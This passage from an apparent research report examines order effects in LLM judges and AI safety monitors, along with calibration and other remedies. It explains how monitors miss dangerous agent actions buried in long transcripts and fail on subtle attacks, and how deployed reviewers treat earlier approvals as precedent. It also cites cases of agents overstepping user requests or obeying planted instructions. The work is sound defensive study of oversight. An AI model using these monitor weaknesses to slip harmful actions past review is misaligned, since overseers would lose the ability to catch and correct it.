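None of the tasks involved safety. Harmful content could draw a model's attention wherever it appears, which would weaken the advantage of early items. But abusive comments are also harder to classify than odd and even numbers, which could strengthen it. If a club asked a model about a whole thread at once and got a different answer after reversing the thread, it would have good reason to distrust the answer.

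### Why the start, and why the end?

Order effects arise partly from how language models process text. A model represents each token using attention, a mechanism that draws information from other tokens. According to MIT News, engineers often apply a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. The first comment in a thread can therefore influence how the model represents every later comment, while the last can't influence any earlier one. The last comment has a different advantage, because it is closest to where the model writes its verdict. Models also use positional encodings, which mark each word's position and can strengthen the links between neighbouring words.

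*Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists and separated the causes of the advantages for early and recent items. It links the advantage of recent items to training tasks that need information from shortly before, and the advantage of early items to left-to-right processing. An older type of network that also works from left to right recalled the start of a list almost perfectly, while T5, which can read its input in both directions, did not favor the start.

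Together, these advantages produce a U-shaped curve, with models using information best at the two ends of the input and worst in the middle. The curve changes with input length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that models were weakest in the middle when the input filled up to half of the context window. With fuller windows, the advantage of the start faded and models did better with material near the end. Similarly, as the lists in the counting experiment grew, items near the end had more influence on the answers of two Gemma models. Early items had more influence on a small Qwen model instead, which was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came in the middle or at the end.

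The U-shaped curve allows both primacy and recency, so which one appears depends on the task. In the criminal cases, both passages were short enough for the models to use in full, and the last one was next to the question, which favours recency. A judge of summaries has to check each one against the article, so the summary beside the article may have the advantage wherever the pair is placed. In a list of 2,000 items, a model that stops early has worked only on the beginning, which favours primacy. The labels of the worked examples in GPT-3's prompts also had an influence, because they formed a pattern that the model could continue.

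No experiment has tested the same models on all of these tasks, so this account is partly a guess. One way to test it is to move the question to the top of the prompt. If the account is right, this should weaken the recency effect in the criminal cases but do little for a model that stops counting after 200 items.

### Long transcripts

A safety monitor may have to read the transcript of an agent's whole session, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Current frontier models miss dangerous actions more often as these transcripts get longer, even when the actions stay the same. How much worse they get varies considerably between models, so a monitor that does well on short transcripts may not be the best choice for long ones.

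This is not strictly an order effect, because a longer transcript adds text rather than just rearranging it. But the practical problem is similar, since material with no bearing on whether an action was harmful changes the verdict on it. Shi and colleagues found that length has a weak influence, but this gives little reassurance here because they studied how length affects the preference between two answers, not whether a judge notices one action in a long record.

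A tester also has to measure false alarms on harmless transcripts of the same length to tell whether the monitor's threshold for flagging has risen or its ability to recognise harm has weakened. Test sets of mostly short transcripts will overstate a monitor's performance in long sessions, so an operator should test it on transcripts as long as those it will be used on.

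## Which corrections reduce order effects?

The surest correction is to leave earlier cases out of the prompt, because text that a judge never receives can't influence it. If the cases have to stay, an operator can vary their order, adjust the judge's probabilities afterwards or tell the judge to ignore them, but these methods are less certain to work. Researchers have tested few of these corrections on safety judges. The closest evidence comes from tests on forum comments, offensive tweets and a compliance system for marketing messages, and the rest comes from general grading and question answering.

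### Fresh contexts

Judging each item in a fresh context removes any effect of the session history and the other items in a batch. Temkit recommends it wherever a single wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Demonstrations, precedents and the parts of the item itself still have to be presented in some order, so their order can still affect the verdict. A verdict given in a fresh context may also be wrong, as GPT-4.1 Nano's overly strict code reviews showed.

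Judging one post per prompt means sending the instructions again with every post. Before any discount for repeated text, the instructions cost fifty times as much as they would with fifty posts per prompt.

For operators who can't judge every item in a fresh context, Temkit suggests batching most items and keeping fresh contexts for those the model is unsure about. Judging by Temkit's own figures, this would probably solve only a small part of the problem. In 88% of the comparisons, the model had given the same verdict every time in a fresh context. The average shift in this group was 0.041, compared with 0.092 and 0.135 in two less certain groups, but the group is so large that it accounts for about 72% of the total shift. This estimate is rough because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

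Removing the earlier judgments may matter more than clearing the whole conversation. In a later test on code review, Temkit replaced fifty earlier judgments with fifty factual questions (such as the capital of France) and their answers. The average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The test covered only two small models and one task, but the result suggests that most of the effect comes from having judged other items, not from the length of the conversation.

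Judging each item in a fresh context has a more serious drawback when the harm is visible only across several items. Suppose one member of the football forum asks which car the referee drives, another answers, and a third adds when he usually leaves the ground. Each comment is harmless alone, but together they break the rule against posting people's whereabouts to intimidate them. A judge that reads them separately will pass all three. An AI agent could likewise divide a harmful task into steps that each look routine.

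The remedy is to have the judge assess larger items. The club can give it a whole thread, or all of one member's recent posts, in a fresh context without earlier verdicts. The club has to decide in advance which comments belong together, because a thousand comments contain 499,500 possible pairs, too many to check each one. The verdict can then depend on the order of comments within the item, but not on unrelated threads.

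### Shuffling and balancing a batch

An operator who does use batches can easily shuffle them. Shuffling prevents one kind of comment from always following another, but it doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. Xie and Alanwar's batches were already random, and some verdicts still changed from one batch to another. Shuffling may be enough for comparing two chatbots over thousands of answers, where the errors partly cancel, but it does little to make a decision to remove one member's post more reliable.

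Balancing means mixing items the judge will probably flag with items it will probably pass. Temkit recommends it because the share of "no" verdicts rose through a sorted conversation but not through a balanced one. Any accurate judge would produce that difference, so it is not evidence that balancing works. The verdicts in the balanced conversation also still differed from fresh verdicts.

Balancing is also awkward in practice. The operator must guess each verdict before the judge gives one, for example with a small classifier. If 5% of comments are violations, a batch of fifty contains two or three on average, so balancing it would require adding dozens of known violations. This might lead the judge to treat violations as common.

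### Averaging over orders

Instead of looking for a neutral order, an operator can run the judge on several orders and average the results:

average probability of a flag = (1/m) Σ p(flag | order j), for j = 1 to m

A judge comparing two answers can see them in two orders, so averaging over every order takes two calls. Four demonstrations have 24 orders and ten have 3,628,800, so trying them all becomes impractical. A random sample of orders is usually enough. If the probability of a flag typically varies by 0.2 from one order to another, the average over four random orders varies by about 0.1, and the average over sixteen by about 0.05.

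Rotation takes fewer calls. The operator repeatedly moves the first demonstration to the end and reruns the judge until every demonstration has been in every position once, so four demonstrations need four calls. In the simplified judge with position weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, each demonstration then has an average weight of 0.375, so two violations and two permitted comments cancel out. Three violations and one permitted comment would still add 0.75 to the log-odds of a flag, because averaging removes the effect of order but not the effect of an unequal mix.

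When a judge compares a pair in both orders, the two verdicts may disagree. The operator can then record a tie or ask a person to decide, but disagreements could be frequent, as they were with Zarei and colleagues' closely matched summaries.

Averaging verdicts over several batches is a poor substitute for judging each item alone in a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over fifteen random batches, and it still differed from the fresh-context verdict on many items. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and posts of 100 characters, judging every post in fifteen different batches of 25 also uses about as much input as judging each post alone.

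Shuffling helps more when the judge gives a single answer about a long list. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers from four models in the counting experiment. In most cases, the model worked through the list from the start and typically stopped within the first 200 of 2,000 items. In a shuffled list, those 200 are a random sample, and their majority would match the full list's about 92% of the time. Having the judge label each item separately and counting the labels with an ordinary program would be safer still, because the program's total doesn't depend on the order.

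### Calibrating against an empty input

Calibration corrects the model's output probabilities without changing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured how much a prompt biased GPT-3 toward one label by keeping the prompt's examples and replacing the test input with one that had no content, such as "N/A". With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a positive review, when it should have been 50%.

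Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received on the content-free input. Dividing by the total then makes the results add up to 1:

q(y) = [p(y | x, C) / p(y | ∅, C)] / Σ [p(y′ | x, C) / p(y′ | ∅, C)]

Here x is the comment, C is the rest of the prompt, ∅ is the content-free input, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Suppose a judge gives the content-free input a 0.7 probability of being unsafe and a real comment 0.6. The ratio for "unsafe" is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, and the ratio for "safe" is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Dividing 0.86 by the sum of the two ratios, 2.19, gives a corrected probability of 0.39 for "unsafe", so the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. Zhao and colleagues skip this last division and choose the label with the larger ratio, which gives the same verdict.

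With two labels, calibration is equivalent to moving the threshold. The judge now flags a comment only if it gives the comment a probability of being unsafe above 0.7, the probability it gave the empty input. In the simplified judge, the examples add the same amount to the log-odds for every comment. Calibration uses the empty input to measure that amount, then subtracts it. If the examples affect some comments more than others, subtracting a single amount can't correct all of them.

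On film reviews with four examples, calibration raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%, but its typical spread between sets of examples fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.0. The choice of empty input used for calibration also matters. With one example in the prompt, the smaller model scored 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibration with the word "the", and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three inputs.

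The method needs extra empty-input calls only once per prompt, so it adds little computation when the examples are fixed. Retrieved precedents change with every comment and a session history grows with every verdict, so each comment would need its own empty-input call.

Calibration is also a problem for safety judges because an empty message really is safe. If a sound judge gave it a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, calibration would treat this correct answer as a bias and in effect lower the threshold for flagging to 0.05. The judge would then flag a comment with an original probability of 0.10, which calibration would raise to 0.68. The method suits tasks in which an empty input favours neither label, such as sorting film reviews, and an operator should check that this condition holds before using it on a moderation policy.

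### Random words and whole batches

An empty input also misses any bias that comes from the task's vocabulary. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-J on tweets, about half of them hateful and half neutral. The model had no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, even though these expressed no opinion about anyone.

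Their method, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the texts awaiting judgment, makes 20 jumbles of average length, and averages the judge's probabilities over them:

p̄(y | C) = (1/20) Σ p(y | jumble j, C)

It then divides by p̄(y | C) instead of the probability on an empty input. The following scores are average macro-F1, as percentages, for hate, irony and offensive language in tweets, with eight examples in the prompt.

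| Model | No calibration | Empty input | Random words from the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, calibrating against an empty input cut GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9. Calibrating against random words helped in every case, including with a later GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions.

The method assumes that the jumbled words carry no evidence of harm. That is reasonable for common words that appear in both hateful and non-hateful tweets, but jumbled threats still contain threatening words. If the judge gave the jumbled words a 0.95 probability of being hateful, calibration would lower a tweet's probability from 0.90 to 0.32, and the judge would pass it. The average score could therefore be good even if the judge missed more hateful tweets, so an operator would need to measure the miss rate separately.

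*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) avoids both empty inputs and jumbled text. It reports that the empty input "N/A" is misleading when a task compares two texts. If the prompt asks whether one "N/A" answers another, a model tends to output "yes" because the two match. On one such task, calibrating against the empty input cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. A judge that compares two answers, or a post with a rule, might have the same problem.

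Batch calibration estimates the bias from the judge's average output on M real items, without needing to know their correct labels:

p̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ p(y | xᵢ, C)

Batch calibration averages the judge's probability for each label over a batch of items, then divides each item's probabilities by these averages. The judge has to process the items anyway, so the method needs no extra calls, and about ten items were enough. The batch is used only in the calculation, so the judge can still read each item in a fresh context. Across 13 general language tasks with one example per label, the method raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. On the task where Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the examples, the order made very little difference after calibration.

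### When the rate of harm changes

Batch calibration works best when the labels are about equally common, because it treats any imbalance in the judge's average prediction as bias. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) also assumes that labels are equally common and acknowledges that this is often false. On a forum where 5% of comments are violations, for example, an unbiased judge should predict "no violation" far more often than "violation".

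Batch calibration can even create the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose the judge reads the referee comment in a fresh context and gives it a 0.3 probability of being a violation. If the average for that hour's comments is 0.1, calibration raises 0.3 to 0.79, and the club removes the comment. If the average is 0.6 because the team has just lost, calibration lowers 0.3 to 0.22, and the comment stays up. The calculation has produced a contrast effect, even though the judge never saw the other comments.

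Zhou and colleagues offer two refinements that reduce this. The first is a running average over all batches so far, in which one heated hour after 99 ordinary ones would count for only 1%, but the average would be slow to reflect a lasting change. The second uses labelled items to choose how much of the correction to apply, from none to more than the full amount. With 128 labelled items, this raised average accuracy by only one point, but the benefit might be larger on a forum where the full correction assumes far too many violations.

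When the rate of harm really has changed, an operator may want to move the probabilities in the other direction. If the judge's probabilities were right at a base rate of b₁ and the rate is now b₂, Bayes' theorem gives:

new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

The odds are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of a permitted comment. When the violation rate rises from 5% to 50%, the odds rise 19-fold. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) calls this kind of change label shift. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same, so a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease than before.

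The formula stops working if the symptoms change too, for example when members invent new slang for threats. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies moving a calibrated LLM judge to a new subject, notes that calibration often gets worse under such changes and that different changes need different corrections. It also warns against relying on simple measures of calibration. A judge that gave every comment a 5% chance of being a violation would look perfectly calibrated on a forum where 5% of comments are violations, but it could not distinguish violations from other comments.

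All these methods need probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. When Temkit designed the main experiment, only OpenAI offered them at an acceptable cost, though models on a user's own machine provide them for free. *TriCalRAG* (2026), which tests models that diagnose faults in computer systems, ran a separate experiment on token probabilities to test whether known label biases explained its lopsided predictions. An operator without access to probabilities can run the judge many times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts instead. That multiplies the cost, and the formula divides by zero if every run on the empty input returns "unsafe". Calibration is also poorly suited to judges that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes the label.

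Even ideal calibration of this kind only moves a threshold. When Xie and Alanwar tried moving the threshold, most of the disagreement between batched and fresh verdicts remained. Calibration therefore suits a fixed set of demonstrations better than verdicts from a long session.

### Warnings and other instructions

Telling the judge to ignore the earlier material is the easiest remedy, and it sometimes helps. Yao and colleagues separately tested two warnings in the instructions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the label effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1. The difference may be due to chance, but the stronger wording brought no extra benefit. Neither warning mentioned the facts of the earlier cases, which had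 also influenced the model's decisions.

Prompts meant to reduce order effects have been less effective. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B not to consider the order of the text, and its accuracy and consistency hardly changed on any of five tasks. Chen and colleagues tried three prompts on three models that had to find the more common label in a long list. One stressed that every item matters, another suggested counting in groups, and the third had the model write its own instructions first. None consistently improved accuracy, and large differences between orders remained.

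Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies for anchoring on GPT-4.1. One told the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. They first tried these on a single summary, with these average scores out of 5:

| Prompt | No earlier score shown | Low earlier score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
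| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the difference between scores with and without an anchor. The warning brought the anchored score closer to the original 4.25, but it also raised the score without an anchor. Looking only at the anchored score would make the warning seem effective, so a test of any remedy should include runs both with and without the earlier material. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the judge still gave lower scores whenever one was present.

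The same remedies worked better on the 441 compliance messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues report the messages that the first classifier got right separately from those it got wrong, and the two sets can be added together. This gives the number of correct verdicts when GPT-4.1 saw no earlier label and when it saw a wrong one:

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 215 (49%) | 175 (40%) |
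| Step-by-step analysis | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) |
| Warning | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) |

A wrong label reduced the judge's correct verdicts by 40 with the basic prompt, 44 with step-by-step analysis, and 16 with the warning. The warning also added fewer tokens per call in the summary test, about 6% compared with 18% for step-by-step analysis. Still, the judge performed best when it saw no earlier label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave out earlier scores wherever the workflow allows.

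### Reminders and repeated checks

A safety monitor can't easily discard an agent's earlier actions, because the later ones may not make sense without them. An operator can help the monitor detect a dangerous action in a long transcript by inserting reminders throughout to look for harmful actions, and by running the monitor several times during the session so that each action is recent at one of the checks.

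Reminders help with obvious attacks, such as a command that sends private files to an unknown server, but do much less for subtle ones. A monitor often catches an obvious attack if the transcript stops just after it, but misses the same attack when hundreds of thousands of tokens follow. A reminder after each action prevents some of these misses. A monitor may not recognise a subtle attack as harmful even when it attends to the right part of the transcript.

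Repeated checks take more compute. If a session has 200 actions of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads about 100 times as much text as it would in a single check at the end. Checking after every tenth action reduces that to about ten times. More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate and twenty independent checks, 18% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one. Checks of the same session are not independent, so the true rate should be lower, but an operator needs to measure false alarms per session to know it.

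### Training for stability

Developers can try to make a model less sensitive to order by training it on each question in several orders, with the same correct answer each time. Chu and colleagues did this with eight orders per question on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models usually became more consistent but less accurate. On questions about search results, Llama 3.2 3B became more consistent partly by repeating the same wrong answers. It gave its most common answer in 86% of the orders, compared with 81% after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 56% instead of 59%.

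Their own method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries an answer and training strengthens the answers that earn a reward. An answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for each answer is:

signal = α(G − B) + (1 − α)(R − G)

R is the reward for this answer, G is the average reward over the eight orders of the same question, and B is the average over all the questions in the training batch. Chu and colleagues intend the first term to reward stability and the second to reward accuracy. But they set α to 0.5, which cancels G and leaves (R − B)/2, so the model receives no separate reward for stability. It learns to be right in every order, and if it succeeds, it is also stable.

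Comparing questions with one another still makes a difference. A common alternative uses only the second term, which compares answers to the same question. If the model answers a question correctly in all eight orders, every answer's score equals the average, so the question gives no training signal. When Chu and colleagues trained Llama this way, its consistency fell slightly on four of five tasks.

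The new method raised Llama's accuracy on the search questions to 63% and its consistency to 85%. The gains were smaller on the other tasks. On film reviews, the task most like a yes-or-no judge's, ordinary training had already brought consistency to between 97% and 99% in all three models, and the new method added at most two points. A club with its own small judge might therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary training on its own labelled comments. None of the tasks involved grading or safety. Also, an operator who rents a model from a company usually cannot train it this way.

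### Larger models and more reasoning

Using a larger model does not reliably reduce order effects either. Scaling GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters did not consistently help on the tasks where Fei and colleagues had found strong vocabulary biases. In Temkit's experiment, the standardised effect was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for the larger GPT-5.2, but 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.27 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores can hide shifts in opposite directions, and the Gemini results are based on fewer calls.

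In the newest evidence, the largest Claude and GPT models tested by Yao and colleagues did not follow the labels on precedents, but the facts of those precedents still affected their decisions. Even the steadiest model in the counting experiment depended heavily on the order.

Reasoning before answering reduced DeepSeek's label effect by about a third. It usually helps monitors with long transcripts too, though not every model benefits. For GPT-4.1, step-by-step analysis made anchoring worse on the summary and had no clear effect on the compliance labels. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity both to apply the policy and to reason from the misleading material. In the counting experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finished more often when allowed five times as much output, but its answers still depended heavily on the order.

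Lowering the temperature can make a judge's repeated verdicts agree more often, but those verdicts can still share the same bias. In Temkit's small test with GPT-4.1 Nano, a lower temperature did not reduce the effect of earlier judgments.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Target | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each item | Session history and other items in a batch | Instructions repeated with every item; harm across several items goes unnoticed | Removes the cause by design |
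| Leaving out earlier scores | Anchoring | Loses any useful information in the score | Removes the cause by design |
| Shuffled or balanced batches | Runs of similar items | Nothing for shuffling; balancing needs a guess at each verdict | Weak; verdicts still differed from fresh ones |
| Averaging over orders | Order of answers, demonstrations or evidence | Two calls for a pair, four or more for four demonstrations | Sound arithmetic; leaves the effect of an unequal mix |
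| Contextual calibration | Bias from fixed demonstrations | One to three extra calls per prompt; needs probabilities | Large gains for a small GPT-3; can fail on tweets and paired texts |
| Domain-context calibration | The same, plus bias from vocabulary | Twenty extra calls per prompt; needs probabilities | Gains on offensive tweets with GPT-J and GPT-3 |
| Batch calibration | Bias from fixed demonstrations | No extra calls; needs probabilities | Gains on general tasks with PaLM 2; misleading when harm is rare or its rate changes |
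| Warnings | Precedents and earlier scores | A sentence or two per prompt | Partial for Yao and colleagues; mixed for Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| Reminders and repeated checks | Actions lost in long transcripts | More reading and more false alarms | Help mainly with obvious attacks |
| Training for stability | Order of examples and documents | Training data and access to the model's weights | Mostly small gains in small models for Chu and colleagues; no judging tasks |
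| Larger models or more reasoning | Any of these effects | Higher price per verdict | Mixed; some effects shrink and others grow |

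## What do order effects do to the reliability of an oversight pipeline?

Operators who monitor a large amount of AI activity usually judge it in stages. A first judge that is cheap to run screens everything, a stronger second judge rechecks whatever was flagged, and people review what remains. An order effect at one stage changes what the next stage receives, so a small shift in the first screen can greatly affect the final result.

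### Which routes are open at each stage

The first screen reads the most items, so batching saves the most money there, but it also puts earlier items from the session in the judge's context. Any bias from a fixed set of demonstrations affects every item screened at this stage. The order of the parts within an item matters too, especially when the item is a long record of an agent's work.

The second judge might read one item in a hundred, so an operator can give each one a fresh context. Precedents are also more practical here, because the search program has far fewer items to look up. But each item already has a verdict when it reaches the second judge, and a developer may pass that verdict along without much thought.

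Human reviewers judge each case while remembering the previous alarms, most of them false, and they may see a machine's verdict before they form their own.

### What deployed systems show their judges

In Claude Code's auto mode, both stages of the monitor read the same record of the session and differ only in their final instruction. The monitor should not see its own earlier denials, because the agent receives them as command results, which Anthropic keeps out of the monitor's input. However, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something earlier in the session as consent, such as the approval of a similar action. That approval had the effect of a precedent, even though it was part of the item being judged.

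OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a list of one developer's changes to the open-source code, includes a change of 16 March 2026 that reused one reviewer session for several approvals. It cleared the session's history before each review so that earlier decisions would not "leak into later approvals". By 19 March the earlier reviews were staying in the session, and *Add guardian follow-up reminder* (Cunningham, 2026) added an instruction that day to treat them as "context, not binding precedent". Warnings of this kind only partly reduced the influence of precedents on DeepSeek.

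*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex was still reusing the reviewer's session in April. To save tokens, Codex had begun to send only the new part of the agent's transcript with each follow-up review. The reviewer therefore read the transcript in pieces, with its own verdicts in between. If Codex had shortened or rolled back the agent's conversation, it sent the whole transcript again, so the layout of the evidence could differ between two otherwise similar reviews.

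According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees a compact transcript of messages, commands and results, plus the exact request. The documentation does not specify whether the reviewer's earlier verdicts are still in its context. If they are, nearly all of them will be approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven, and three of those denials led the agent to stop and ask the user. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's request and 99.3% of those caused by instructions planted in a web page or file. The paper does not compare a reviewer that keeps its history with one that starts fresh.

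A third system comes closest to the three-stage pipeline. In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes monitors that review its staff's sessions with AI agents after the fact. A second stage discards 95% of one monitor's flags. The pipeline summarises the most worrying actions that remain, and researchers read about 50 records a week. The monitor runs many times over a single transcript, so each verdict is based on much of the agent's history. The description does not specify whether later runs receive the verdicts of earlier ones, or whether the second stage receives the first monitor's verdict.

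### A thousand false alarms for ninety real ones

A hypothetical pipeline reads 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. The first screen flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. The 1% rate is plausible because one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1% of internal traffic.

The table shows what happens when a session history or a new order of demonstrations changes these rates:

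| First screen | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 3% | 90 | 10 | 2,997 | 2.9% |
| Only 80% caught | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Lower threshold, 3% false alarms | 96 | 4 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| Higher threshold, 80% caught | 80 | 20 | 283 | 22% |

In the second and third rows, one error rate rises and the other stays the same, so the screen is worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. In the last two rows, only the threshold moves, and the screen tells them apart as well as before (d′ is about 3.6 throughout).

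More false alarms can lead to more misses. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers need 91 hours for the baseline and 257 hours for the second row. If a team had only 91 hours and picked the second row's alarms at random, it would review 35% of them and find about 32 of the 90 harmful transcripts that the screen had flagged, leaving the other 58 unread.

A drop in the catch rate to 80% is harder to notice. If false alarms stay at 1%, the total number of alarms falls from 1,089 to 1,079, and reviewers can't see the ten extra misses in their queue. If the threshold has moved, the queue shrinks by two-thirds and a much larger share of the alarms is real. A manager who looked only at the queue would think the monitor had improved, even though the number of misses had doubled.

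A second judge reduces reviewers' load but causes more misses. The second stage of auto mode cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It therefore kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true alarms. In the invented pipeline, the same proportions would leave reviewers with 80 harmful transcripts and 47 harmless ones.

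That saving depends on the second judge's independence. Seeing the first verdict halved GPT-4.1's corrections of marketing messages. If it also halved the share of false alarms that the second judge cleared, reviewers would get 523 harmless transcripts instead of 47.

Hiding the first judge's verdict from the second does not make the two fully independent if they read the same text in the same order. Suppose each judge alone would wrongly flag 1% of 99,900 harmless transcripts, or 999. If their errors are unrelated, both judges will flag about ten of the same transcripts. If the layout of the evidence leads them to make the same mistakes, both will flag all 999.

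### Errors that share a session

When a judge gives fifty verdicts in one conversation, they share much of their context. If an early run of threats makes the judge more lenient, it may be too lenient on dozens of later items. Fifty verdicts from fresh contexts have no such cause in common. Statisticians describe the similarity of errors within a group by a correlation ρ, and its cost by the design effect. For m items a session:

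design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 items a session and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. This means 10,000 verdicts provide as much information about the judge's average error rate as roughly 2,900 independent verdicts would (10,000 / 3.45).

Even a correlation of 0.05 can reflect a large difference in error rates between sessions. For a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, it could arise if the error rate were 3.3% in half of the sessions and 16.7% in the other half. The value of 0.05 is only an assumption here, and an operator would have to estimate the correlation from the judge's own sessions.

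Making sessions longer adds little information. At this correlation (ρ = 0.05), a session of 50 verdicts gives about as much information as 14 independent verdicts, and a session of 500 gives about as much as 19. The limit is 20 (1/ρ), however long the session. An operator who wants a more precise estimate needs more sessions.

Ignoring the correlation between verdicts in the same session can produce false findings in benchmarks. Suppose a judge finds that one model fails 10% of 10,000 safety tests and another fails 11%. If all the verdicts were independent, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. With a design effect of 3.45, it is only 1.2 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. Researchers can get an accurate margin of error by resampling whole sessions instead of single verdicts. A larger sample won't remove a bias that is the same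 in every session, such as leniency after any history at all.

Correlated false alarms can also make rules that count denials interrupt harmless work much more often than the false-alarm rate suggests. Claude Code stops relying on its monitor after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that three given actions in a row would all be denied would be about 1 in 16 million. But an agent that meets a false denial often tries something similar, and the judge may deny that too. If each false denial raised the chance of another to 30%, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 2,800.

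### What a guaranteed threshold assumes

Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee on their error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a monitor that follows a model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. The operator picks a limit ε for the false-alarm rate and sets the threshold on labelled examples. In the simpler of their two methods, with n harmless examples of which k would trigger an alarm, the condition reduces to:

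(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 harmless examples and a 1% limit on false alarms, the operator chooses the highest threshold that flags no more than nine of them. The false-alarm rate on new traffic, averaged over possible sets of examples, will then be at most 1%.

The same rule can limit misses, but it needs harmful examples, which are scarce. A 5% limit requires at least 19 of them even if the monitor catches every one, and a 1% limit requires 99. Anthropic's test set of real overstepping had 52 examples.

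When Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on harmful conversations, false alarms generally stayed within the limits. But limiting false alarms does not limit misses. When an older safety classifier scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, the monitor always caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later traffic are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. An operator breaks this assumption by setting the threshold with fresh contexts and then running the judge in long sessions, because the session can change the scores. Other differences between test and use can also change them. Eiras and colleagues found that changing the style of the judged text raised safety judges' miss rates by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

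Setting the threshold using long sessions helps, but the guarantee then covers only the average over those sessions. A monitor with a 1% limit could flag 0.2% of harmless items early on and 1.8% later. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a score may depend on the step at which it is taken, and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

Schirmer and colleagues' second method gives a stronger guarantee, that the limit will hold for all but a small share of the sets of examples an operator might have drawn. Correlated examples weaken this guarantee. Suppose the operator treats 10,000 examples from shared sessions as independent when they carry only as much information as 2,900 independent ones. A limit that should fail for 5% of sets would then fail for about 19%. That figure comes from a normal approximation, and Schirmer and colleagues use a more cautious bound, so the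 failure rate for their method would differ. Taking one example from each session avoids the problem.

### How one wrong verdict becomes several

Suppose the football club's judge wrongly passes a threat, and the club stores the decision as a precedent. A search program later retrieves it for k similar comments, and each time it raises the chance of a wrong verdict by q. If the club stores those verdicts as well, each error leads to R = kq further errors, and the total per original error is:

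1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R), if R is below 1

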